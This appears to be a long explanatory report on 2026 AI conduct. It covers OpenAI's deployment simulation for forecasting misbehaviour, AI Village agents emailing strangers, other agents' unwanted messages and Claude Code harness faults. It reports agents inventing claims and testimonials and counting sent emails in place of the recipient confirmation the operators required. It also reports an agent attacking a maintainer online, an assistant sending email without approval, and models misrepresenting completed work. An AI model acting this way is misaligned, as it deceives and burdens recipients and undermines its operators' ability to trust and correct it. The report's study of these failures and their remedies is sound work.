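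These are strong results for coding, where many commands can be run for real on copies of the code. They do not show that the error for calculator hacking is gone, because that behavior occurred in ChatGPT with a web browser. The researchers also spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, so a different judge might find flaws this one missed.

### Replaying public conversations

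Researchers outside OpenAI cannot use its private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to the release of their anonymized chats. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five recent OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each. They then compared the rates of misbehavior in these replies with those in real ChatGPT use.

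The old chats were a better guide than one might expect. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent conversations. When they compared two models using the WildChat replays, they correctly identified the better-behaved one 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

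Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the one in deployment. The collection ends about 18 months before GPT-5.1 was released, so the model could not have been copying the habit from earlier replies in the conversations. An outside group could in principle have found the behavior without OpenAI's help.

Tool habits were otherwise the weakest area. Sheahan and Carroll singled out six categories as closest to the work of agents, including calculator hacking, lying about tools and false claims of background work. They report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the other categories. They do not show how they calculated that number, and it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, since the six make up most of that group. Larger errors for the six are still plausible, because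 about two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders also lack access to a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader but left the tool calls visible, the average error for misalignment rose only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader can't easily tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing them. But outsiders can detect many nuisances without this access, for example by counting compliments or repeated phrases in the replies.

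However, the WildChat experiment had advantages that an outside researcher would lack. Sheahan and Carroll ran the replays with ChatGPT's safety systems and could check the results against private data. An outsider would normally use the API and would not know which forecasts were badly wrong.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misbehavior in invented scenarios. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

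One explanation is that a model's everyday faults are a good indication of how it behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores may partly reflect ordinary failings, such as weak handling of uncertainty. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 could share the same bias.

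### Later use in system cards

OpenAI used deployment simulation again for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, describing the method as "still experimental" and warning of "sometimes significant biases". For example, OpenAI believed that removing personal details from conversations to protect privacy might cause the grader to report wrongly that the model had invented facts.

For the same release, OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions with simulated tools. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4, but nearly all the cases were minor. Some were nuisances, such as starting to change things when the user had only asked a question. A conventional coding test would probably miss this because it gives the model a task and checks whether the result works.

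In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported no calculator hacking in simulated replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. This is encouraging, but the simulation had badly underestimated this behavior before. If the error were still as large, replaying 100,000 conversations with a model that did this as often as GPT-5.4 would produce about 1.7 flagged replies on average, and none about 18% of the time.

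OpenAI had improved the simulation by then. It also began comparing a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so that an error affecting both equally would cancel out. On this basis, OpenAI expected Sol to misrepresent what work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI tested the system by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations, the median error for misaligned behaviors was a factor of 1.5, and several of the errors were too large to be due to chance.

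OpenAI does not apply the method to every release. The July card reports it only for Sol, not for the two smaller models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) has no section on deployment simulation. That release coincided with complaints about ChatGPT's swearing, though a search limited to misaligned behavior might have missed the swearing anyway.

By September, OpenAI was using the method to look for problems more serious than nuisances. It simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and recorded about 53% fewer flags for higher-severity misbehavior than with Sol. In the July card, that level of severity included deleting cloud data without permission.

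The last step of the method, checking the forecasts after release, has been harder to keep up. OpenAI changed the simulation so much after GPT-5.5 came out that it could not fairly compare its forecasts for that model with the real rates. It said in the July card that it would prioritize making such checks possible.

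## Unwanted emails and messages sent by AI agents

OpenAI replays old conversations to find faults in how a model serves its user. An agent with an email account can also annoy people who never asked it for anything. The programmer Rob Pike, for example, was annoyed by an unsolicited thank-you note he received from Claude Opus 4.5 on Christmas Day 2025.

The note came from the AI Village, a public experiment run by the charity AI Digest. It gives models from several companies their own computers and Gmail accounts, a shared group chat, and a new goal every week or so. Adam Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, told Willison that the Gmail accounts let the team see how well agents handle real-world tasks, such as running a shop or organizing an event.

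On 22 December the operators gave ten agents the shared goal of performing "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as possible that week. The message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), did not mention email. Within minutes the agents divided up the work, and several planned to write thank-you notes to strangers.

### Six minutes from address to email

Willison reconstructed the Pike email from the data behind the Village's public replay page. Opus logged these steps (times are in UTC):

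- 18:37: It had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email even if their profile hides it.
- 18:39: It had typed the subject line.
- 18:42: It had typed six paragraphs about Pike's career.
- 18:43: It had clicked "Send" and checked that its Sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59.

Opus recorded the email as its third act of kindness that day, after notes to the programmers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, and started looking for a fourth recipient. No human reviewed the email before Opus sent it.

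AI Digest says the agents sent "hundreds" of these emails but gives no exact total. On the first day, Opus sent 11 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. By Christmas Day, a running tally of "acts" had reached 157. These counts come from a summary that another Claude model wrote, and AI Digest warns that the summary may contain mistakes.

At least one of the summary's dates seems to be wrong. According to the summary, Opus found complaints from van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov, at 18:10 on Christmas Day, which would mean it knew that people objected before it wrote to Pike. But Opus did not email van Rossum until 18:28, so it can't have had his reply by 18:10. An agent also commented that the complaints justified the operators' "new policy", which they announced on 26 December, so the agents probably read the complaints that day, after the Pike email.

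### An earlier batch full of false claims

The agents had been writing to strangers for weeks before the kindness goal. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that in autumn 2025, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. Willison quotes an earlier version of the post that said the agents "sent" about 300, and that claim is still easy to find.

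Some of the false statements began with a misreading. The agents had built a tool that checks whether people are eligible for benefits, and they offered it to charities. Heifer International turned it down in two replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The agents repeated and exaggerated this claim in later emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 was telling other charities that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, even though Opus 4.1 had recorded the rejection in its own notes.

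Other claims did not originate this way. When the agents promoted a word puzzle to journalists, most were accurate at first but began inventing users and testimonials after five to ten emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only seven emails in this period, all truthful.

AI Digest has not published a count of false statements in the December thank-you notes. But Pike was angry that a machine had thanked him at all, regardless of whether the note was accurate. Willison similarly criticized Tekofsky's post for focusing on errors, arguing that the agents should not have been emailing strangers without human review even if every word was true.

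The two batches also show that a more capable agent can be a bigger nuisance. In autumn, the emails didn't reach most of their intended recipients because the addresses were invented, but by December Opus could find real addresses.

### How a kind goal produces spam

Nobody told the agents to send spam. In a review of the year, Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, wrote that the incident happened "without human prompting". That is fair as far as the choice of email goes, but the operators had asked for as many acts as possible. The rest followed in ordinary steps:

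1. The agent looks for a kind of act that it can finish and count. An email takes a few minutes. Fixing a bug in someone else's software takes longer, and the owner has to accept the fix.
2. It measures what its tools can confirm. The operators had said that an act would count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. The agents instead wrote a procedure called "Law M" for proving that an email had been sent. GPT-5.2 told one educational charity that no reply was needed, so its email was unlikely ever to meet the operators' condition.
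3. It treats silence as harmless. By Christmas Day the agents had received one confirmed positive response, from the owner of a chair-caning business, and they took it as encouragement.
4. It saves the tally in its memory, and the next session begins with a search for another recipient.

The missing ingredient is the recipient's time. Suppose an email has a probability *p* of pleasing someone, the pleasure is worth *b* minutes to them, writing takes the sender *s* minutes and reading takes *r*. A considerate sender writes only if

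*pb* > *s* + *r*.

A sender who ignores the reader's time will send an email whenever *pb* > *s*. If one recipient in 100 would value the email at 20 minutes of their time, *pb* is 0.2 minutes. A person who needs ten minutes to write it won't bother. An agent that puts no value on its own time or the reader's will send it to everyone it can find, even though reading it takes half a minute and leaves the average recipient worse off. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* makes the same point about marketing, calling cold outreach "an attention tax" that AI has made easier to impose.

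Some people also receive far more of these messages than others. Haiku wrote to Linus Torvalds and Brendan Eich on Christmas Eve, and the next day Opus listed both as candidates for its fourth email. The operators had warned the agents not to all attempt the same thing, but language models are trained on similar text and tend to produce the same famous names.

### What the operators changed

On 26 December, the day after the Pike email, the operators added a ban on unsolicited emails to the agents' prompt. The agents complied and began preparing contributions to open-source software instead. Thirty-seven minutes after announcing the email ban, the operators banned those contributions too, along with comments on GitHub. The email ban had moved the agents' activity to another channel, much as Claude would have replaced "Certainly" with a different affirmation if Anthropic had banned only that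 word.

Mitigation took four days from the start of the kindness goal. But AI Digest had already described the autumn emails on 21 November, 35 days before the ban. Binksmith acknowledged that "we probably should have made this prompt change sooner". He explained that the agents had emailed few people until recently, that he expected the wasted time to be minimal, and that the reaction had been more negative than the team predicted.

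His estimate of the time was reasonable. If 300 people each spent a minute on an email, they lost five hours in total. But he underestimated how strongly some recipients would feel. Van Rossum replied only "Stop," and Abramov wrote back that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed the matter.

AI Digest later replaced the ban with an approval system, described in *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, June 2026). An agent that wants to contact a stranger must submit the recipient and the text to the operators, who approve the message only if it would provide substantial value to the recipient. Agents may answer people who wrote to them first, and may contact other AIs freely.

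Binksmith says the reason for the new system is that the agents tend to overestimate the value of their messages or don't consider it at all. The approval step is still a mitigation, because it catches the resulting messages without correcting the tendency. Correcting it would take further training, which only the companies that make the models can do.

### Other agents in 2026

The Village's emails came from an unusual experiment, and Tekofsky warns against generalizing from it because it shows only that certain behaviors can happen. But people with no connection to the Village reported similar messages in 2026.

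On 18 August, a developer known as JayJay mentioned his database software in a Hacker News discussion with over a thousand comments. He writes in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* that two agents found the comment, read his website, looked up his email address and wrote to him. One offered research on his competitors, and the other criticized his prices and offered help with marketing. Both disclosed that they were AI. The harm was minimal, but a human salesperson would probably not have read so far down the thread for one prospect.

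The security expert Bruce Schneier received two such emails in September. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) suspects that models learned from their training data that he is someone to write to about random security problems. One sender described itself as a Claude agent with a server, $4.75 in a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It said its three rules were not to borrow its operator's identity, not to forge documents or get around identity checks, and not to claim to be human. These rules all concern deception and would not stop it from writing to strangers, which its goal gave it a reason to do.

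The other email offered Schneier some research. Its sender had contacted 497 sites running the discussion software Lemmy and found eight whose sign-up forms contained instructions meant to trip up bots. A security writer might well find that interesting. This is a difficulty for any rule against unsolicited mail, because some of it is welcome.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In January, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set it up to email him a daily news digest. After he gave it access to his iMessage account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Boyd blamed hastily assembled software, so the fault may have been in the harness rather than the model's judgment.

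Agents also send unwanted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. A maintainer has to read each one before accepting or closing it. In a case discussed by the blog AI Weirdness, an agent submitted code to a project that did not accept AI-written contributions, then published a blog post attacking the maintainer. More angry posts followed. Six days later, someone claiming to be the agent's operator came forward and denied having asked for the attack. The instructions this person shared were not obviously hostile. The pull request alone would have taken the maintainer a few minutes, but an attack on a named person can damage their reputation, which is more than a nuisance.

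### Assistants that write in the user's name

The agents in the Village wrote from their own accounts, but a personal assistant usually writes from its user's account, so an unwanted email can embarrass the user as well as annoy the recipient.

The clearest complaint is about Instinct, an assistant in private testing in August 2026. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) reports that Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of an investment firm, said it had sent an "innocuous" email on her behalf. Testers also found that Instinct could still show a user's inbox hours after the user had withdrawn its access, a privacy fault more serious than a stray email. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, refers to "emails", but an AI system wrote that summary, so the plural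 is weak evidence that Instinct sent more than one.

A month later, a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from his Gmail account without permission. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) presents this as an allegation. If the claim is true, few people would call the incident low-harm.

Both complaints predate Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September. A dot looks for ways to help even when its user hasn't asked for anything, so it has many more occasions to send an unwanted message. OpenAI's main safeguard is to keep this search separate from any action. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes the company as saying that dots search with read-only tools, which can open a connected app but not change or send anything. In OpenAI's example, a dot noticed that a tester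 had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists "Custom Rules", where users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts.

Users of other assistants may have to impose the same restriction themselves. *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) advises against letting Claude send emails without the user's approval.

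### Why the annoyance leaves no trace

Ratings, support tickets and usage figures come from a product's users, so they leave out the people who receive an agent's emails. Those recipients often can't tell which company to contact.

An agent's own records can make unwanted emails harder to find. Opus logged the Pike email as complete and ticked off every check: it had clicked "Send", Gmail had confirmed it, the Sent folder had grown, and the message was visible there. An engineer searching the logs for failures would have missed it. A user rating would not have helped either, because the email seemed to meet the operators' goal.

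Recipients who do complain will probably reply to the email, and the reply goes to the agent. Binksmith says that the Village's agents often don't read incoming mail or act on it. Abramov's complaint got through only because Opus happened to open it and pass it on.

Complaints also understate the problem, because most people delete an unwanted email without complaining. Suppose an agent writes to 200 strangers, 60 of them are annoyed, and one in 30 of those complains. The operator would receive two complaints and could easily conclude that the other 198 people were content.

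The company that made the model is even less involved in sending the messages. Anthropic had no part in running the Village, yet Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic would email strangers. They blamed the wrong organization because of the signature, "Claude Opus 4.5". With OpenClaw, there may be no company to complain to, only the person running the software.

Pike's case became known because he is famous and posted about it, and because AI Digest publishes its agents' transcripts, which Willison downloaded. An outsider could not download a private assistant's records.

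Operators could detect much of this unwanted email even when recipients don't know where to report it. They could count, for example, an agent's first messages to strangers, emails returned because the address doesn't exist, and replies that ask the sender to stop. In autumn 2025 most of the Village's emails went to invented addresses, so a count of returned mail would probably have alerted the operators within days.

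### What the remedies would have stopped

The cases above let us compare three remedies: approval before sending, a daily limit on messages (here, ten), and a label that identifies the sender as an AI.

| Case | User's approval | Ten messages a day | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village email to Pike | Only if the reviewer considered Pike's interests | No, it was the agent's third that day | Already had one |
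| OpenClaw's 500 messages | Yes | Yes, after the first ten | No |
| Instinct's email | Yes | No | No |
| Sales emails to JayJay | Probably not, if the sender wanted customers | Probably not | Already had one |

User approval is the strongest of the three, but it protects the user more reliably than the recipient. Stanton would have stopped an email she didn't want to send, but someone selling marketing services would approve 200 emails that no recipient wants. AI Digest avoids this problem by judging messages on their value to the recipient, but a company could not expect every customer to do the same.

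If a user has to approve all 40 emails an assistant drafts in a day and each takes 15 seconds to check, approvals take ten minutes a day, and the user may start clicking "yes" without reading. Requiring approval only for first messages to new people would cut this to one minute if four of the 40 were such messages. AI Digest's exemption for replies follows the same logic.

Requiring approval also causes delays. On the afternoon of 26 December, the Village's agents asked for permission to launch a website where people could request help, and had no answer by the end of the day. Needing approval works against the purpose of AI Digest's experiment too, which is to show what agents do with little human intervention.

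An approval step may be only an instruction, which doesn't technically prevent an agent from sending a message. The Village's agents have been told to ask first, but they also have a computer with internet access. Willison first thought the operators should have disabled the Gmail accounts instead of changing the prompt, then realized that an agent could sign up for free webmail elsewhere. A consumer product that sends only through connected accounts is easier to control, because the software can hold a message until the user approves it.

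Volume limits barely affect most users, since few people need to write to dozens of strangers a day. They are best at stopping runaway loops like Boyd's, and they work even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. But a limit on each agent is weak when one operator runs many. Ten agents each sending five emails a day would still have sent 200 in the four days before the Village's ban. The limit would have to apply to all of an operator's agents combined.

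Adding a label also takes little effort, although fewer people may answer the user's emails. Labels help recipients decide how much attention an email deserves, and JayJay noted with apparent approval that neither of his correspondents had used a fake name and photo. But a label can't make an unwanted email welcome. The note to Pike carried a prominent notice that he was dealing with an AI system, which was what he objected to. A label is more useful if it names the person or organization responsible, which would have spared Anthropic some of the blame.

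Giving recipients a contact address that a human reads would do the most to close the monitoring gap. One agent that emailed Schneier promised that replies would reach it, which meant they would go to the agent rather than a person. Recipients can only complain after the first email, but the operator can prevent more by keeping a list of people who have asked not to hear from any of its agents. The operator would do most of the work, since it has to read the complaints, and someone running a single assistant at home may not want another inbox to check.

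Willison would go further and leave every decision to contact a stranger to a human. This would have prevented the Village's emails, but it wouldn't guarantee restraint, since people send spam too. It would also rule out some useful work. In 2025 the Village's agents recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed and, with help from human volunteers in the chat, raised about $2,000 for charity. AI Digest's rule that a message must be worth the recipient's time is harder to apply than a ban, but it addresses what Abramov and van Rossum complained about.

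## Three Claude Code changes in March and April 2026

People who receive an unwanted email from an agent often don't know where to complain. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a feedback command, a public issue tracker and engineers who answered them online, but Anthropic still took seven weeks to explain what had gone wrong.

Claude Code reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Some also disliked its manner. One user in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks* said it kept remarking that it was late and suggesting they stop for the day.

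On 23 April Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. None of them altered the model's weights (the numbers set during training). The changes did not affect customers who used the models directly through the API.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Old reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
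| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

### A default that most users kept

The effort setting controls how long Claude reasons before it acts. More reasoning usually gives better answers, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to high, and some users found the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. The company made medium the default on 4 March, describing it in the release notes as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" (copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*).

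Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic knew what it had changed, so it did not have to search for a bug. It first tried to make the setting easier to notice with a startup message and an on-screen selector, but most users stayed on medium. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Pro users of the desktop app and of Cowork, a related Anthropic product, could not change the default.

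The 34 days in the table are correct for only some customers. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the release of 7 April restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who paid through the API or a cloud provider. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans did not get it back on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 until the release of 22 April, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*. A Max subscriber who stayed with Opus 4.6 therefore had the lower default for 49 days. Anthropic said it had resolved all three issues by 20 April, but this fix came two days later.

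### How Claude forgot why it was acting

Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts. Claude Code normally sends that reasoning back to the model with every later request, so the reasons for each edit stay in the model's context. To avoid reprocessing a long conversation with every request, the API stores a processed copy, called a prompt cache. If the user is away for too long, the copy expires, and the next message uses more of their allowance because the whole conversation has to be processed again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, in which a user returns to a conversation of 900,000 tokens and uses a significant part of their allowance on one message.

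On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to reduce this cost. If a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, keeping only the most recent block. Because of a bug, it repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session.

An invented session shows the effect. A user asks Claude to correct the dates on a booking website.

1. Claude reasons that the invoice page needs the old date format and should stay as it is (A). It then works out that the fault is in the time-zone conversion (B), and repairs it. The user goes to lunch for 70 minutes.
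2. The user asks for tests. Claude notices that the sample data is in London time, so the expected results must be too (C), and writes the tests.
3. The user asks Claude to run them. Claude decides that the one failure comes from an old test that has nothing to do with dates (D).
4. The user asks Claude to tidy up the new code.

| At the start of | Reasoning kept, as designed | Reasoning kept, with the bug |
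|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | B | B |
| Step 3 | B, C | C |
| Step 4 | B, C, D | D |

At step 4 Claude can still see the messages and the code, but not its reason for using London time. It may think the London times are a mistake, change them and break its own tests. Then it has to work out C again, and will soon lose it again. If the user sends another message while Claude is using a tool, the bug also deletes the reasoning for the task in progress.

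The intended design would also have caused some forgetting, because it too deletes A after lunch, and Claude might then go on to change the invoice page. Anthropic added a less drastic remedy for Pro users on 4 April. When they return to an expired session, a hint shows roughly how many tokens the next message will use, so they can decide whether the old conversation is worth that many tokens.

The bug also used up allowances faster. The cache covers a new request only up to the first difference from the stored text, so deleting a block of reasoning makes everything after it miss. Suppose the conversation is 100,000 tokens long and cached text counts at a tenth of the normal rate. Ignoring new text, ten requests after lunch should count as 190,000 tokens, with 100,000 for the first and 10,000 for each of the other nine. If all ten miss the cache completely, they count as 1,000,000, more than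 five times as much. The real increase was probably smaller, because the text before the deleted block could still match. Anthropic believes these misses explain the separate complaints about allowances running out too soon.

Some people return throughout the day to sessions they have left idle for an hour, which Anthropic called a corner case. Willison had 11 such sessions open when he read Anthropic's explanation, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

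### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, writes more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic, this helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. When it released the model, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final response, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

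While investigating the complaints, Anthropic tested the prompt again with a broader set of evaluations, removing one line at a time to measure its effect (ablation). In one evaluation, the word limits had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. The company withdrew the limits on 20 April but did not explain why they lowered the scores. A likely reason is that the text between tool calls also serves as notes for the model's next steps.

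A 3% drop is hard to notice in ordinary use. Suppose Claude normally completes 80% of a developer's tasks and the limits reduce this to 77%. Someone who gives it 20 tasks a day would see about 18 failures over the four days instead of 16. A company testing each version of the prompt on a separate set of tasks would need about 2,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces that number.

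Anthropic found that the line caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing lines one at a time from the finished prompt can detect such a combination, because if two lines are harmful only together, removing either one restores the score. But if either line is enough to cause the harm, removing just one doesn't restore the score, so both appear harmless. Testing every pair would solve this, but a 40-line prompt would need 780 paired removals, compared with 40 single ones.

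Some users doubted that Anthropic had removed the word limits. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found brevity instructions in the prompt after Anthropic announced the reversal. But the user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", not the word limits, so Anthropic may have removed the limits and left other requests for brevity in place. InfoQ also argued that the user's workaround confirmed Anthropic's diagnosis because it improved the output. This is weak evidence because the workaround countered several instructions at once and only one person reported the result.

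### Why the faults were hard to separate

The three changes began at different times and affected different people. The table below compares two customers who use Opus 4.6 with the default settings, often return to old sessions, and install every update immediately.

| Dates | Team subscriber | Max subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium effort | Medium effort |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium effort, lost reasoning | Medium effort, lost reasoning |
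| 7–9 April | Lost reasoning | Medium effort, lost reasoning |
| 10–15 April | None | Medium effort |
| 16–19 April | Word limits | Medium effort, word limits |
| 20–21 April | None | Medium effort |

On 12 April, one of these two users would have correctly said that Claude Code had recovered, and the other would have correctly said that it had not. A third user who always started new sessions would never have encountered the caching bug. Anthropic said the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that early reports were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback.

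The Hacker News thread of 6 April was just as mixed. Several heavy users had noticed nothing wrong, and some credited their habit of dividing work into small, well-specified tasks. Another commenter found that they had sworn 2.1 times as often per message to Claude in the past week as in the three weeks before, and concluded that either the model or their patience had got worse. Someone else pointed to an independent performance tracker that showed no problem. But a tracker that runs each test in a new session never leaves a session idle for an hour, so it would miss the caching bug however many tests it ran.

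Anthropic's staff used a version of Claude Code that included an experiment with message queuing, which made the caching bug harder to reproduce. In the public version, an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning hid the bug in most terminal sessions. Testing the public version therefore only partly solves this problem. The tester also has to use one of the configurations where the bug appeared, leave a session idle for an hour and then resume it.

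The caching change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by employees. Anthropic later tested its automated Code Review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a newer model with more context might prevent some bugs of this kind. However, the test covered only one bug, and Anthropic didn't report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raised on sound code. Opus 4.7 also had not been released when the bug shipped.

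A simple chart of cache misses on the second and later turns after an idle hour might have exposed the bug sooner. The bug made the cache fail repeatedly in resumed sessions, so these misses should have jumped soon after 26 March. Anthropic says it manages its cache use carefully, but an overall average could have hidden the jump if resumed sessions were a small part of the traffic.

Anthropic reacted much faster to faults that produced error messages. Its 7 April release, which restored high effort for some customers, also broke certain connections through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. The requests failed with an error code, and Anthropic released a fix the next day. On 15 April it limited how often Claude Code would retry a failed request, but it removed the limit a day later because outright failures had increased.

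The changelog also lists other harness faults that users could easily have mistaken for a worse model:

- Large sessions could lose part of the conversation when a user resumed them. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April, the same day as the caching bug.
- Error reports from before an edit sometimes reached the model after it, so Claude reread files that it had just changed. The repair came on 16 April.
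- Subscribers who had switched off telemetry got a cache that expired after five minutes instead of an hour, until 14 April. A short coffee break could therefore cost them a full reprocessing of the conversation, and they were sending Anthropic less data from which to notice it.

The three causes therefore probably do not explain every complaint. Anthropic released 14 versions of Claude Code from 7 to 18 April, which made it hard for users to link a change in behavior to a particular update.

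### An early diagnosis that didn't last

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Her audit covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ. She found that Claude used to read several files before making a change but had begun editing almost immediately, and that it more often stopped early or asked for unnecessary permission. She linked these changes to shallower reasoning and concluded that nobody could trust Claude with complex engineering.

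Cherny replied on 6 April that part of the analysis probably rested on a misunderstanding. Claude Code had hidden the model's reasoning from users since February, so the saved files could make it look as if Claude had stopped thinking. This is a fair objection to her estimates of reasoning depth, but it is less convincing as an answer to the change in reading and editing, because tool calls were still visible. A better objection to that finding is that the sessions came from one team. A commenter suggested that the team's code had grown so tangled that Claude could manage only quick fixes.

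Cherny also named two real changes: the lower effort setting and adaptive thinking, a feature introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February in which the model sets how much it reasons on each turn. About five hours later, after reading five transcripts from a user, he gave more weight to adaptive thinking. Posting as bcherny, he wrote that every request in the transcripts had used high effort, so the lower default had not caused the problem. Claude had invented details, such as a version number, on turns where it had done no reasoning. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off while his team investigated. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had sent the transcripts soon posted new failures.

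Neither of Cherny's replies mentioned the caching bug, which was then 11 days old. Anthropic's later explanation included the bug but left out adaptive thinking. Cherny's first suspicion may have been wrong, or there may have been a fourth problem that Anthropic considered separate.

The three causes also don't fully explain Laurenzo's complaint. InfoQ found that her symptoms closely matched them, but she dated the shift to between late February and early March, before the caching bug or the word limits existed. Only the change in default effort falls within that period, near its end.

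### Suspicions of deliberate degradation

Many users believed that Anthropic was deliberately weakening Claude to save computing power. Demand had grown quickly, there had been outages, and the company had tightened usage limits at peak hours. A memo by OpenAI's revenue chief claimed that Anthropic had failed to secure enough capacity, though OpenAI, as a competitor, had an interest in spreading that view.

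Anthropic's explanation did not end the speculation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that some users felt "gaslit" because the company's first replies had implied that nothing was wrong or that users were at fault. Several said they had canceled their subscriptions. Anthropic told Nolan that its infrastructure had been "stretched" but that the faults had specific technical causes, and it wrote in its postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models."

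The denial is credible if it means that Anthropic did not secretly replace or weaken the model. Anthropic told users about the lower effort setting in a dialog box and in the release notes. The caching bug made the company process more text, so it makes no sense as a way to save computing power.

The suspicion still had some basis. All three changes were meant to reduce Claude Code's token use, and Anthropic lowered the default effort knowing from its tests that this slightly reduced intelligence. It gave shorter waits and longer-lasting usage allowances as its reasons. Both benefit users, but using fewer tokens also saves the company money, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted.

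The charge of silence is also partly justified. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that developers need a signal while a problem is happening, not a detailed explanation weeks later. The changelog entry for 10 April lists dozens of fixes but doesn't mention the deleted reasoning, and the entries for 16 April don't mention the word limits. Anthropic had fixed the caching bug four days before Fortune published its first article on the complaints on 14 April, yet it declined to answer the magazine's specific questions on the record. In a short notice on 10 April, Anthropic could have told users that the forgetfulness had been real and that abandoned sessions were worth trying again.

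### More than an annoyance for some

A forgetful agent mostly wastes an experienced developer's time and money. But Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, warned that beginners would miss the flaws and put serious defects into working software. His team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. That figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 3%, which covers only the word limits and one evaluation.

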